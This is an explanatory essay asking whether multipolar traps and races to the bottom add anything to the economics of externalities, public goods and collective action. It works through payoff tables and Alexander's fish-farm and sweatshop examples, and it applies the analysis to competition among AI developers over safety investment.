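# Multipolar traps and market failure: do races to the bottom add anything to externalities, public goods and collective action problems?

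## The claim that multipolar traps are ordinary market failures

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each participant gains by sacrificing a shared value, so all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. If two rival states both double their armies, the balance between them stays the same and each has less money for everything else. The phrase comes from blogs, and people now use it for the competition between companies that develop advanced AI, where the value at risk is attention to safety. Economists have studied what look like much the same situations for about a century, under names such as "externality" and "public good", and have remedies for them. A fair number of readers therefore ask what the newer term adds. If it only renames a market failure, people worried about a race between AI developers can use the remedies economists already have.

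### Alexander's essay

The term spread from "Meditations on Moloch", an essay that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander takes the figure from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, where Moloch stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks that nobody asked for. He personifies the system to show how unlike a person it is, since it can continue even if everybody hates it.

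An imaginary country with two rules shows how this could happen. Every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks, speaks against or fails to enforce either rule. All the citizens loathe the rules, but each obeys because they expect the others to enforce them.

Alexander then lists fourteen cases closer to real life. Ten are races, including the prisoner's dilemma, fish farms that pollute a lake they share, rats that overrun an island, sweatshops, families who take a second job to afford a house near a good school, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulation to attract business. The other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress) are cases of stagnation. Something, usually social stigma, limits the competition enough that nobody falls to the bottom, but everyone keeps wasting resources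 and no one can stop the waste alone. For example, a scientist who adopts stricter statistical methods while colleagues don't will have fewer striking results to publish.

A single principle is supposed to explain all these cases. People competing for some prize get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, while those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once everyone has taken it, their relative standing is about the same as before, but all of them are worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats when the next chance arises.

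Alexander gives four reasons why the world hasn't yet reached the bottom: spare resources, physical limits on how far competitors can go, firms' need to please customers and politicians' need to please voters, and coordination through governments and social codes. He argues that new technology weakens the first three.

### What economists mean by market failure

An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off, by their own preferences, without someone else becoming worse off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. The two properties are independent, and a small table shows that an outcome can have one without the other. The payoffs come from *Moloch games*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly value or sacrifice it. Each cell lists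 A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the value | B sacrifices it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the value** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A sacrifices it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the value, A gets 1 by keeping it too and 2 by sacrificing it. If B sacrifices it, A gets −1 by keeping it and 0 by sacrificing it. A therefore does better to sacrifice it whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both sacrifice it and get 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that isn't Pareto efficient, since both firms would prefer to keep the value and get 1 each. The other three outcomes are efficient, even the lopsided ones, because any move away from them hurts at least one firm.

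Markets do not always work this way, and the first welfare theorem gives conditions under which they don't. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1969) summarized the theorem by saying that if markets are universal, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. "Competitive" means that everyone knows the prices and that every buyer and seller takes them as given, because none is big enough to move them. "Universal" is more demanding. It means that people must buy, at a price, everything that affects their welfare, and that what a firm can produce must not depend on what other firms decide. The theorem also assumes that people know what they are buying and always want a little more of something.

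The proof starts with a hypothetical allocation that makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the new bundle, or they would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, because they could have used the money left over to get something they liked better. So the new allocation costs more in total at the going prices. But firms were already earning all the profit they could at those prices, so no feasible production plan is worth more, and the better allocation is therefore not feasible.

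Economists mostly use the theorem in reverse, reasoning that if a market's outcome is inefficient, one of the conditions must have failed, and then looking for which one. A factory's smoke may affect neighbours who have no say in its price, or a seller may be large enough to set the price or know something about the product that the buyer doesn't. These are called market failures, a term that Francis Bator, an economist at MIT, introduced in 1958, according to *Market Failure in Context* (Marciano and Medema, 2015). Bator sorted them into three types: those that arise when no one can charge for the use of a resource, those that come from increasing returns to scale (which lead to monopoly), and public goods.

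The theorem does not cover fairness. It also applies only to markets, which excludes armies, legislatures and tumours. Economists get round this second limit by using "market failure" more broadly. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* defines it as a Pareto-inefficient result of market interactions, then adds that people may use the term loosely for any interaction with such a result, even outside markets.

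### The dispute over whether the idea is new

The complaint about renaming began in the comments on *Moloch* (Armstrong, 2014), a LessWrong post that discussed Alexander's essay a week after it appeared. A commenter called Lumifer remarked that the word "externalities" was notably missing from the essay. An externality is an effect of one party's action on another that the acting party neither pays for nor gets paid for, and there is a large literature on it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that Alexander's idea was more general. One of Alexander's examples concerns coffee growers who use a toxic pesticide that their customers don't know about, which is a problem of unequal information. Firms that drop everything superfluous to stay competitive are doing what economists normally applaud.

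The reply about firms is much stronger than the reply about information. The information reply shows that "externality" is the wrong word, but it doesn't answer the wider suspicion that these traps are ordinary market failures, because unequal information is also a standard market failure. The reply about firms raises a harder problem. If ruthless cost-cutting counts as the market working, then either nothing has gone wrong in such cases or something has gone wrong that the standard account misses. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* takes the first view, arguing that Alexander's passage on capitalism merely describes perfect competition, where by definition no firm can afford to behave differently.

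Elsewhere in the LessWrong thread, the commenter lukeprog was surprised to find no academic name for the pattern, which he thought resembled the tragedy of the commons and a few other things without matching any of them. Others soon suggested the economist Robert Frank's term "positional arms race", in which rivals' spending cancels out. That term is a much closer fit than "externality", and it predates the essay. Another commenter corrected a popular summary that described people making sacrifices to win a "zero-sum" competition. Although rank is zero-sum, the game as a whole can't be, because everyone can lose at once. In the table above, the payoffs add up to 2 in one cell and 0 in another.

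Economists had also described the general situation before Alexander did. Ten years earlier, David Friedman (2004) wrote in *Private and Political Markets Both Fail* that market failure has no more to do with markets than with governments, battles and families. In *Market Failure*, a later version of the argument, Friedman describes five thousand men with spears facing a cavalry charge. If they all stand, most will live. But one man who runs barely changes the odds that the line will hold and greatly improves his own odds of surviving, so each does better to run whatever the others do. They all run, and most of them die. Friedman calls this an inefficient outcome due to an externality. Alexander's prisoner's dilemma does not seem to add anything to this analysis.

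*Multipolar Trap*, an entry on the Second Renaissance forum, makes this claim most strongly. It describes the trap as "seemingly identical" to a collective action problem (one where people share an interest but each would rather leave the effort to others) and files it in a category for new terminology that duplicates existing concepts. But it wrongly treats the country of electric shocks as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better to defect whatever the others do, whereas these citizens would do better to stop shocking themselves if they expected everyone else to stop enforcing the rules. Their situation therefore has two equilibria, one horrible and one pleasant, and economists have a separate theory for such cases. Existing concepts may well cover all multipolar traps, but someone still has to work out which concept applies to each case.

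*Moloch games* makes the most careful attempt to say what the new word adds to "collective action problem" and "externalities". It proposes viewing the whole group as if it were pursuing a goal, using the idea of a potential game. In such a game, a single function assigns a number to every outcome, and whenever one player changes course alone, the function rises or falls by exactly what that player gains or loses. The firms in the table have such a function. If the function is set to 0 where both firms sacrifice the value, it falls to −1 when A alone goes back to keeping it, because A drops from 0 to −1. It falls again, to −2, when B does the same, because B drops from 2 to 1. (The post prints −3, an arithmetic slip that leaves the order unchanged.) The function is therefore highest where both firms have given the value up and lowest where both have kept it, so players who follow only their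 own interest move towards the outcome that both like less.

This is a neat way to see the problem. But one commenter pointed out that if the payoff for mutual sacrifice were 5 each, the game would still have a potential function and everyone would be happy with the outcome, so having such a function can't be what makes a game a trap. Potential games were also already in the game theory literature, and the post openly says that its main contribution is to rename them.

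The argument was still going ten years after the essay. Arepo (2024), in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to match their community's vocabulary to academic terms, and proposed "tragedy of the commons" for Moloch. Mo Putera preferred "coordination failure due to positional arms race". Linch thought that the core idea, that a Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient, was close to trivial, but that the essay was a better way to teach it. Arepo did not require the old and new terms to be exact equivalents, and asked whether the new one adds anything, for instance by connecting separate fields. That seems the right test. The word has certainly spread. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* covers a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, with Moloch in its title, on language models that compete for audiences.

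### The reduction thesis

Most of these critics were writing comments and short posts, and none makes the full case against the term. Put together, their points form the reduction thesis, the claim that multipolar traps are nothing more than standard market and collective action failures. The argument has three premises.

1. Every multipolar trap is a Pareto-inefficient equilibrium.
2. Every such inefficiency is a failure that standard theory already names.
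3. Each named failure has a known remedy.

Premise 1 has support from people who favor the term. Ruby and Ravid, in *Moloch*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, define the phenomenon as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can escape by acting alone. Most of Alexander's races fit. The sweatshops may not, since customers gain from the low prices, and the outcome could be efficient once those gains are counted. Cancer doesn't literally fit, because cells have no preferences that could make them better or worse off.

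Premise 2 depends on how one reads "names". CORE Econ permits a loose sense of "market failure" that covers any Pareto-inefficient result. In that sense, the premise is true by definition and uninformative. It is informative only if it means that each trap falls under a particular failure with its own theory. This is harder to check than it sounds, because Arrow could find no clear general definition of "externality" in the literature. Arrow also held that market failure is a wider category than externality, which counts against Lumifer's one-word diagnosis.

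People who say "it's just a market failure" usually make three claims at once. The classification claim is that every multipolar trap is an instance of a failure already named in standard theory. The explanation claim is that standard theory explains why the trap arises and what is lost in it. The remedy claim is that the standard remedies (taxes, liability, property rights, treaties) would fix the trap if applied. Premises 1 and 2 imply only the classification claim. The remedy claim requires premise 3, and the explanation claim needs a separate argument.

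Pareto efficiency compares outcomes by the preferences of a given set of people. When competition changes what those people want, or replaces them with others as it does among Alexander's rats, an economist may correctly identify a market failure and still miss part of the loss, because the people who would have minded are no longer there. Marciano and Medema make the related point that "failure" has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses the standard the market is supposed to meet.

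A remedy can work even if the people applying it don't classify the problem correctly. A school that punishes cheating protects its honest pupils whether its head teacher thinks of cheating as an externality, an arms race or a moral wrong.

Even if multipolar traps are market failures, governments may not be able to fix them. Econlib's *Is Market Failure a Sufficient Condition for Government Intervention?* argues that it isn't, because an externality shows only that a market falls short of an ideal model, not that a government would do better. Arrow warned that the instruments of government are themselves scarce, so the best available correction may still fall short of efficiency. Friedman accepts the standard diagnosis and the logic of taxing harmful activities, but thinks market failure is on balance an argument against government. He argues that voters, politicians and lobbyists hardly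 ever bear the consequences of their decisions, so the same failure is normal in politics but exceptional in private markets. Alexander, who has far more faith in regulation, concedes that governments fall into traps too.

The remedy claim therefore depends heavily on the words "if applied", because governments can fail to apply a remedy that is available. CORE Econ describes the case of chlordecone, a pesticide that banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used from 1972 to 1993. It washed into the rivers and the sea, destroyed the livelihoods of fishing communities and poisoned people who ate the fish. The case is easy to classify as an externality, since the growers saved money by using a chemical that harmed other people. The remedies were also clear. According to CORE Econ, an obligation to pay for the damage would have greatly reduced the use of the chemical, and the United States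 banned it in 1976. The French government had reports of contamination a few years later but did not ban it until 1990, and then, under pressure from the plantation owners, gave them an exemption for three more years.

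## Externalities: which competitive harms count

A new bakery takes customers from the old one across the street, and a dye works that empties its vats into a river ruins the water for the laundry downstream. Economists treat the dirty river as a market failure and the lost customers as part of a properly working market. The classification claim depends heavily on how this distinction is drawn, because many races to the bottom look more like the bakery case than the river case.

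### What makes an effect external

The idea of an externality goes back to Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who published *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020) quotes several of his examples, including factory smoke and a landowner's rabbits, kept for sport, that overrun the neighbour's land. In each case one person helps or harms another incidentally, and there is no practical way to collect payment or enforce compensation. Pigou's formal statement, quoted in *The Problem of Externality* (Dahlman, 1979), also requires that the people affected be "not producers of like services". Pigou presumably wanted to exclude ordinary competition, but read literally, the phrase excludes every harm that one rival does to another, including a poisoned river if both firms make the same thing.

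Later economists looked at how a harm travels instead of who suffers it. By the 1950s, according to Medema (2020), they had lost sight of actual pollution and wanted to know which condition for an efficient economy an externality breaks. James Meade's example, from 1952, was an orchard next to some beehives. The beekeeper's honey depends on how many apple trees the grower plants, and the grower can't charge the bees for nectar. Two years later Tibor Scitovsky separated effects like this from effects that work through prices. A firm's profit can be written as

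profit = p × f(L, x) − w × L

where L is the labour it hires, w the wage, p the price of its product, and f the amount it can produce. The term x stands for something another firm does. If the other firm changes x, the same labour yields a different output, and the effect is a technological externality. If the other firm changes only p or w, our firm can produce exactly as much as before but earns a different amount. That is a pecuniary externality. The dye works changes x for the laundry, while the new bakery lowers p for the old one.

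William Baumol and Wallace Oates, in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975), gave the definition of an externality that many economists still use. The first condition is that someone's welfare or production depends on real (non-monetary) quantities that others choose without particular attention to the effect on that person. The second is that those others do not pay, or receive, an amount equal to the harm or benefit they cause. The word "real" excludes price effects. Under this definition, rivals can be victims like anyone else if the harm reaches them by another route.

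Arrow explained why such effects cause inefficiency. Suppose that each person's effect on each other person were a separate commodity with its own price. With n people and m ordinary goods, there would be n²m of these commodities, and if people could trade them all, the first welfare theorem would apply again. The inefficiency therefore comes from the lack of markets for these effects, not from the effects themselves. Arrow gave two reasons why these markets are missing. A seller of clean air can't withhold it from neighbours who refuse to pay, and each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would push them towards an efficient price.

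Even a genuine externality may not be worth correcting. In 1962, James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine proposed that an externality matters for efficiency only if someone could change the activity so that the affected person is better off and the person causing it is no worse off. Suppose you would pay at most $5 to stop a neighbour's piano playing, and the neighbour would not give it up for less than $20. The noise is an externality, but no payment could end it and leave both of you better off.

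### The fish farms

Alexander first told the story of the polluted lake in Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a text from about five years earlier. A thousand identical farms, each with a different owner, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

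If k farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 699 | $1 | $301 | $210,700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to their own waste, a gain of $299 however many others have done the same. Each filter is worth $1,000 a month to the farms together, but $999 of that goes to other owners. So although every owner would like all the filters to run, none has a financial reason to run their own. By the time 400 farms have switched theirs off, even Steve, who did so first, earns less than when all the filters were on, but he would still lose $299 a month if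 he alone switched his back on.

The case passes Buchanan and Stubblebine's test. The other 999 owners could pay Steve $300 a month to run his filter, which would leave him $1 better off and them $699 better off together. It also meets both of Baumol and Oates's conditions, since the harm reaches the other farms through the water and Steve pays nothing for it. The harm doesn't depend on the farms competing as sellers, because the numbers would be the same if each farm sold a different fish to different customers. Slate Star Codex classes the story under "coordination problems" and uses "externalities" only for effects on people outside a trade, such as the neighbours of an incompetent wasp farmer. But the standard definition covers both, so at least one of the best-known multipolar traps is a textbook externality.

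In the story, the owners try to save the lake with a voluntary pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and one by one they leave to do the same. Alexander concludes that this can end with nobody willing to sign. With these payoffs, a slightly better ending is possible if the members can hold each other to the pact and it lapses when too few remain. When s farms use filters and the rest pollute, each member earns s − 300 dollars, so once 301 farms have joined, members earn more than the nothing they would earn in a fully polluted lake. At that size nobody wants to leave, because the pact would lapse and they would lose their $1, and nobody wants to join, because outsiders earn $301. Together the farms then earn less than a third of what they would if all of them used filters.

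A tax does much better. Any charge above $299 a month on farms without filters makes it cheaper to run one. A Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, would be $999. With identical farms, either charge gets all the filters running and nobody ends up paying it. The higher figure would matter if some filters cost, say, $800, because those are still worth running for the lake's sake and a $300 charge would not be enough to make their owners do it. (Real harms are rarely this easy to price.)

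Alexander's own, cruder solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who won't use a filter. Alexander points out that dividing the lake into private parcels would not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries. But a single owner of the whole lake would run every filter, and a thousand owners might do the same if they could make and enforce an agreement.

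### The sweatshop

Alexander's garment maker is a harder case. He runs a sweatshop at minimal profit and would like to pay his workers more, but then he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would drive him out of business. The rivals harm him only by lowering the price at which he can sell, not by damaging his machines or cloth, so the externality is pecuniary.

Economists have good reason to treat such harms as causing no overall loss. If the rivals push the price of a shirt down from $10 to $9, sellers lose $1,000 and buyers gain $1,000 on every thousand shirts that people would have bought anyway. The same is true of any price change, because every unit sold is also a unit bought. The seller's loss may be painful, but under the conditions of the first welfare theorem, nobody could reverse it and leave both sides better off.

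For the owners this is still a trap, provided they care about wages as much as Alexander supposes. Each would prefer that all of them paid decently, but none can afford to do it alone. But a failed cartel has the same structure. Every shirt maker would also prefer that all of them charged more, and Arrow notes that all the firms in an industry would profit from forming a monopoly. Hardly anyone regards their failure to form one as a market failure, because the customers count too. If every factory raised wages at once, the workers who kept their jobs would gain, and shoppers would pay higher prices. Since that makes some people worse off, the low-wage outcome may well be Pareto efficient.

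The remaining complaint is that garment workers have too little and shoppers too much. This complaint about distribution may be very serious. Arrow says that when the conditions for efficient markets hold, all complaints about competitive prices are about distribution, and that the way to address them is to transfer income directly.

Nintil doubts that there is a trap. It argues that sweatshops pay more than other local jobs and that their owners don't seem to care much about the workers, so low pay reflects what the owners want rather than a failure to coordinate. That may be right about many real owners, but it doesn't answer Alexander's hypothetical, in which the owner does care. Nintil also thinks that owners should have to tell workers about dangers in the factory. A worker who doesn't know that the building is unsafe, or whose town has a single employer with the power to hold wages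 down, is the victim of an ordinary market failure that doesn't come from the competition Alexander describes.

The externality comes back if we suppose that the owners care about all garment workers and not just their own. A raise at one factory would then please the other owners, who pay nothing towards it, so by Arrow's reasoning a market is missing. (An owner who cares only about his own staff and can't afford to give them a raise has a tight budget, not an externality.) Arrow was uneasy about going this far, because if one person minding what another does counts as an externality, so does disapproval of other people's private lives. He left open whether policy should ignore some preferences of that kind.

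Another exception arises when people can't insure against their losses. The gains and losses in the shirt example cancel in dollars, but a dollar may be worth more to the person who loses it. With a full set of markets, people would insure themselves against losing money when they most need it, but a garment worker usually can't buy insurance against her factory closing. If a price war shuts it, she loses her wages when she badly needs the money, while each shopper saves a little without needing it much. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that pecuniary externalities generally do cause inefficiency when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect. Taxes or subsidies could then make everyone better off, even if the government can't supply the missing markets and knows no more than the people trading.

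Their theorem shows that some improvement generally exists, but not that higher wages in sweatshops would be one. The exception is very broad, since markets are never complete. Arrow had already observed that many risks and most future transactions have no market.

So on Alexander's description, the sweatshop is a trap for the owners, but for society at large it is a question of who gets what. This is a difficulty for the classification claim. A defender can call the owners' sympathy for one another's workers an externality, or the missing insurance, but with enough ingenuity one can find an externality in almost any situation.

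### When everything is an externality

Dahlman shows that monopoly and public goods, which Bator had listed as separate types of market failure, can also be treated as externalities. A monopolist who restricts output makes consumers worse off. They would pay for more output, and only the cost of arranging the deal prevents it. Any inefficiency can be redescribed in this way, because an inefficiency is a situation where somebody's choices leave others worse off than they need be and no bargain has fixed it. If "externality" is used this broadly, the classification claim is as empty as it was under the loose sense of "market failure".

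Dahlman's main argument goes further and holds that any side effect we still observe must be too expensive to remove. Suppose smoke from a steel mill dirties the linen at a laundry. The laundry's owner would have to negotiate with the mill to reduce the smoke, then check that it kept its word. If that costs more than clean linen is worth, it is better to leave the smoke alone. Dahlman treats these transaction costs as just as real as the cost of transport. Anyone who calls the remaining smoke a market failure is assuming that a government would do better, which Econlib says still needs to be shown. The concept of externality is therefore "void of any positive content" when used as proof that a market has failed.

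On this view, if a pact costs more than $700,000 a month to negotiate and police, the polluted lake is efficient unless the King can do the job for less. It seems fair to ask anyone who proposes a King to show that he can. But a bargain may be worth its cost even if nobody has struck it. Mike stays out of the pact because he earns more that way, not because talking to his neighbours is expensive. Arrow makes a similar point about states, which often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all because each holds out for most of the gain. Dahlman could count such behaviour as a transaction cost too, but the term would then be as elastic as "externality".

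Fleurbaey and colleagues prefer the broad meaning. They propose to call any influence on a third party an externality if no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns private and social benefit. Their examples include how parents treat their children and how a manager who causes conflict affects an office. The philosopher Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, calls this broad use "externality profligacy" and worries that it encourages governments to tax or regulate things that are not economic problems, or not even public ones.

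The line between harm through prices and harm through pollution is also open to challenge. In *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, the law professor Madison Condon recalls that in 1878 the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes compared a railroad's freedom to charge what it pleased to a right to make "noxious vapors". Holmes had monopoly in mind, however. A railroad that sets its own prices violates one of the conditions of the first welfare theorem, unlike a shirt maker with a hundred rivals.

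Baumol and Oates's definition is more useful than the broad one because it excludes some cases, which makes the classification claim falsifiable. It covers the lake, where it also identifies the harm to tax, but not the sweatshop.

### Under-investment in AI safety

The same distinction helps with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failures among the obstacles to managing the risks of AI. It argues that companies have weak incentives to invest in safety when the harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and that many of these harms fall on third parties. If somebody uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim suffers harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The report calls this a typical market failure, and it is one by Baumol and Oates's definition.

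A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. By itself that loss is pecuniary, like the shirt maker's, and customers who get a useful product sooner are better off. The market fails if the rival is faster because it leaves other people to bear the risk, or if customers can't tell which product is safer. If every developer had to pay for all the harm its systems did, and could afford to, a careless one would have no unfair advantage. The inefficiency comes from the harm developers don't pay for, which competition makes worse. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law can make developers pay, partly because responsibility is split between those who build a model and those who adapt, deploy or use it.

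The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), relied more on market structure. It argued that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra unit is cheap to supply, and products become more valuable as more people use them. Its example was early airlines that cut corners to keep fares low. It also acknowledged that direct studies of the AI market were lacking, and that concern for their reputation might push companies to invest more in safety.

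Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since modeled a market in which competition does push the other way, toward more spending on safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't reflect the full benefit of its safety work.

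This is nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it happens because the firms in the model pay for their own accidents. Tsoy considers lesser errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and sets catastrophic risks aside. The result is not reassuring about harms that firms don't have to pay for.

Bengio and colleagues add that governments face the same choice between speed and safety, especially if they expect other countries not to take comparable precautions. Unlike the shirt maker, a country that loses a military lead has not been undercut on price, and no savings to shoppers offset its loss, so the usual reason for dismissing competitive harms doesn't apply.

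## Public goods, the prisoner's dilemma and Olson's collective action problem

Clean water in the fish farmers' lake is a public good, which means that one farm can use it without leaving less for the others and that nobody can shut a farm out. The owners are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and most economists would add that they have a collective action problem. All three terms fit the lake, but they mean different things, and treating them as synonyms can make very different traps look alike. A public good is a kind of thing, a prisoner's dilemma is a pattern of payoffs, and "collective action problem" is a loose name for any situation in which a group has trouble getting what its members want.

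### How much of a public good is enough

Paul Samuelson gave the condition for an efficient supply of a public good in 1954. With a private good such as bread, each person buys loaves until one more is worth only what it costs. A street lamp is different because everyone on the street uses the same one, so the benefits add up. It is worth adding lamps until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is what one more lamp is worth to one person and MC is what it costs.

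Suppose three households share a dark lane and a lamp costs $100. The first lamp is worth $60 to each household, a second $40 and a third $20. Together they value the three lamps at $180, $120 and $60, so they should buy two. But no household will pay $100 for something worth $60 to it, so if each decides alone, nobody buys a lamp.

Experimenters study this problem with a game. Four players each get $10 and can put any part of it in a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays 40 cents to each player, whoever put it there. A player who contributes g dollars when the pot totals G dollars ends up with 10 − g + 0.4G dollars.

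| Players who contribute all $10 | Each of them ends with | Each player who gives nothing ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10 |
| 1 | $4 | $14 |
| 2 | $8 | $18 |
| 3 | $12 | $22 |
| 4 | $16 | – |

A player who contributes a dollar loses 60 cents, however much the others give, but the group receives $1.60. So each player does best by giving nothing, although each of the four would be $6 better off if they all gave everything.

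More generally, if each dollar contributed returns m dollars to each of n players, the game is an n-person prisoner's dilemma when m is less than 1 and nm is more than 1. With four players, m must be between 0.25 and 1. If m is above 1, even selfish players contribute, so there is no dilemma, though the pot is still a public good. If m is below 0.25, the group gets back less than it puts in. The lake meets both conditions, since a $300 filter returns $1 to each of a thousand farms.

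A prisoner's dilemma can also arise without a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes ocean fish stocks as a common good, because anyone can fish but a fish caught by one boat is not available to another. Crews that overfish may still face the same dilemma as the four players.

### Schelling's either-or choices

Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) analysed binary choices that affect other people. In the simplest version, players are identical and their payoffs depend only on their own choice and on how many others cooperate. The important question is then which option gives a player the higher payoff when few others cooperate, and which does when many cooperate.

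| If few others cooperate, it pays to | If many others cooperate, it pays to | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| hold out | hold out | Nobody cooperates (a prisoner's dilemma, if all would prefer that everyone did) |
| hold out | cooperate | Everyone cooperates or nobody does |
| cooperate | hold out | Some cooperate and others don't |
| cooperate | cooperate | Everyone cooperates |

The prisoner's dilemma is therefore one case among several. For that case, Schelling also asked how many people must cooperate before they are better off than if nobody did, and called this number k. In the pot game, k is 3, because three contributors get $12 each and two get only $8 each. In the lake example, k is 301, which is why the filter pact could survive with 301 members. A group can benefit from cooperation without including everyone, provided that the k members tolerate outsiders who do even better.

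The hockey players in Schelling's title show how hard it can be to tell the cases apart. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick in 1969, *Newsweek* explained why players still chose not to wear helmets. Some were vain, many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from opponents. If a helmet slows a player's reactions, he is worse off wearing one no matter how many others do, as in the first row of the table. Ridicule probably fades once helmets are common, as in the second row. A league rule works in both cases, but if the league dropped it after a few seasons, players would keep wearing helmets if ridicule had been the only obstacle and stop if the disadvantage was real.

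### Do five conditions define every such trap?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions that he presents as necessary and sufficient for what he calls a structural tragedy. There must be several independent players, and each must choose between restraint and an advantage that harms the others. Each must do better by taking the advantage, whatever the others do (dominance). All must prefer restraint by everyone to restraint by no one, and they must be unable to enforce an agreement. Dasdan finds all five conditions in ten cases, including overgrazed pastures, climate change, AI development and the long working hours that the title refers to. Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week, but Dasdan argues that competition makes firms turn higher productivity into more output instead of more leisure.

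The first four conditions describe the n-person prisoner's dilemma again. They guarantee that the free-for-all is the only equilibrium and that everybody dislikes it. The fifth condition is that the players can't get out, so it follows trivially that they stay in.

The claim that all five conditions are necessary is wrong. Take the two firms that each decide whether to keep a costly value, and suppose firm B now gets 0.5 instead of 2 if it sacrifices the value while A keeps it. Sacrificing is no longer dominant for B, because B gets 1 if both firms keep the value. But A still does better to sacrifice it whatever B does, and B then does better to follow. This is still the only equilibrium, and both firms still end with 0 when they could have had 1 each. One player with a dominant reason to defect can therefore be enough to produce the trap, which matters if only some AI developers are reckless.

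Several of the cases also don't fit. Dasdan lists bank runs among the tragedies with dominance, but says a depositor gains from withdrawing "if others might withdraw". If everyone else leaves their money in the bank, a depositor who doesn't need the cash has no reason to take it out. Bank runs therefore belong in the second row of Schelling's table, along with Alexander's country of electric shocks and at least part of the helmet story. Dasdan could reserve "tragedy" for the first row, but then the checklist wouldn't cover all multipolar traps, and bank runs would no longer belong on it.

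For AI, it is hard to satisfy both dominance and the preference for universal restraint. Dasdan argues that a developer gains a decisive lead by racing if its rivals hold back, and must race if its rivals race. But a developer that expects to win might prefer the race to universal restraint. Dasdan answers that nobody knows who will win, that a lead may not last, and that a hasty winner faces the same catastrophe as everyone else, so even winning has a negative expected value. If winning is that bad, though, a developer seems to have no reason to race while the others hold back. The two claims are compatible if a developer racing alone would have time to be careful and a developer in a close race would not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how AI risk depends on competition, and the checklist can't establish it. Dasdan concedes that it is also uncertain whether developers take catastrophic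 risks into account at all. If they don't, Dasdan expects a milder tragedy of duplicated research and bidding wars for staff.

### Olson on who pays

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. When a trade association wins a tariff, the whole industry benefits, including firms that never paid dues. The tariff is a public good for the industry, though not for its customers, and each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

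Whether anybody pays depends on how the gain is divided. Suppose the tariff is worth $10 million to the industry and the campaign costs $1 million. A thousand equal firms would gain $10,000 each, so none would fund it. But a firm with a fifth of the market would gain $2 million and could sensibly pay the whole bill. Olson called a group "privileged" if one member's share of the gain exceeds the full cost. The small firms then get their tariff for nothing. *Getting Organized and Taking Action*, a teaching chapter on collective action, describes this pattern as the meek exploiting the mighty. Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good, because the large firm ignores what more lobbying would be worth to the others.

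Large groups have more trouble providing collective goods because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, nobody notices when one member stops contributing, and the group is harder to organize. Olson explains the large organizations that do exist by selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For instance, a union might offer cheap insurance only to its members.

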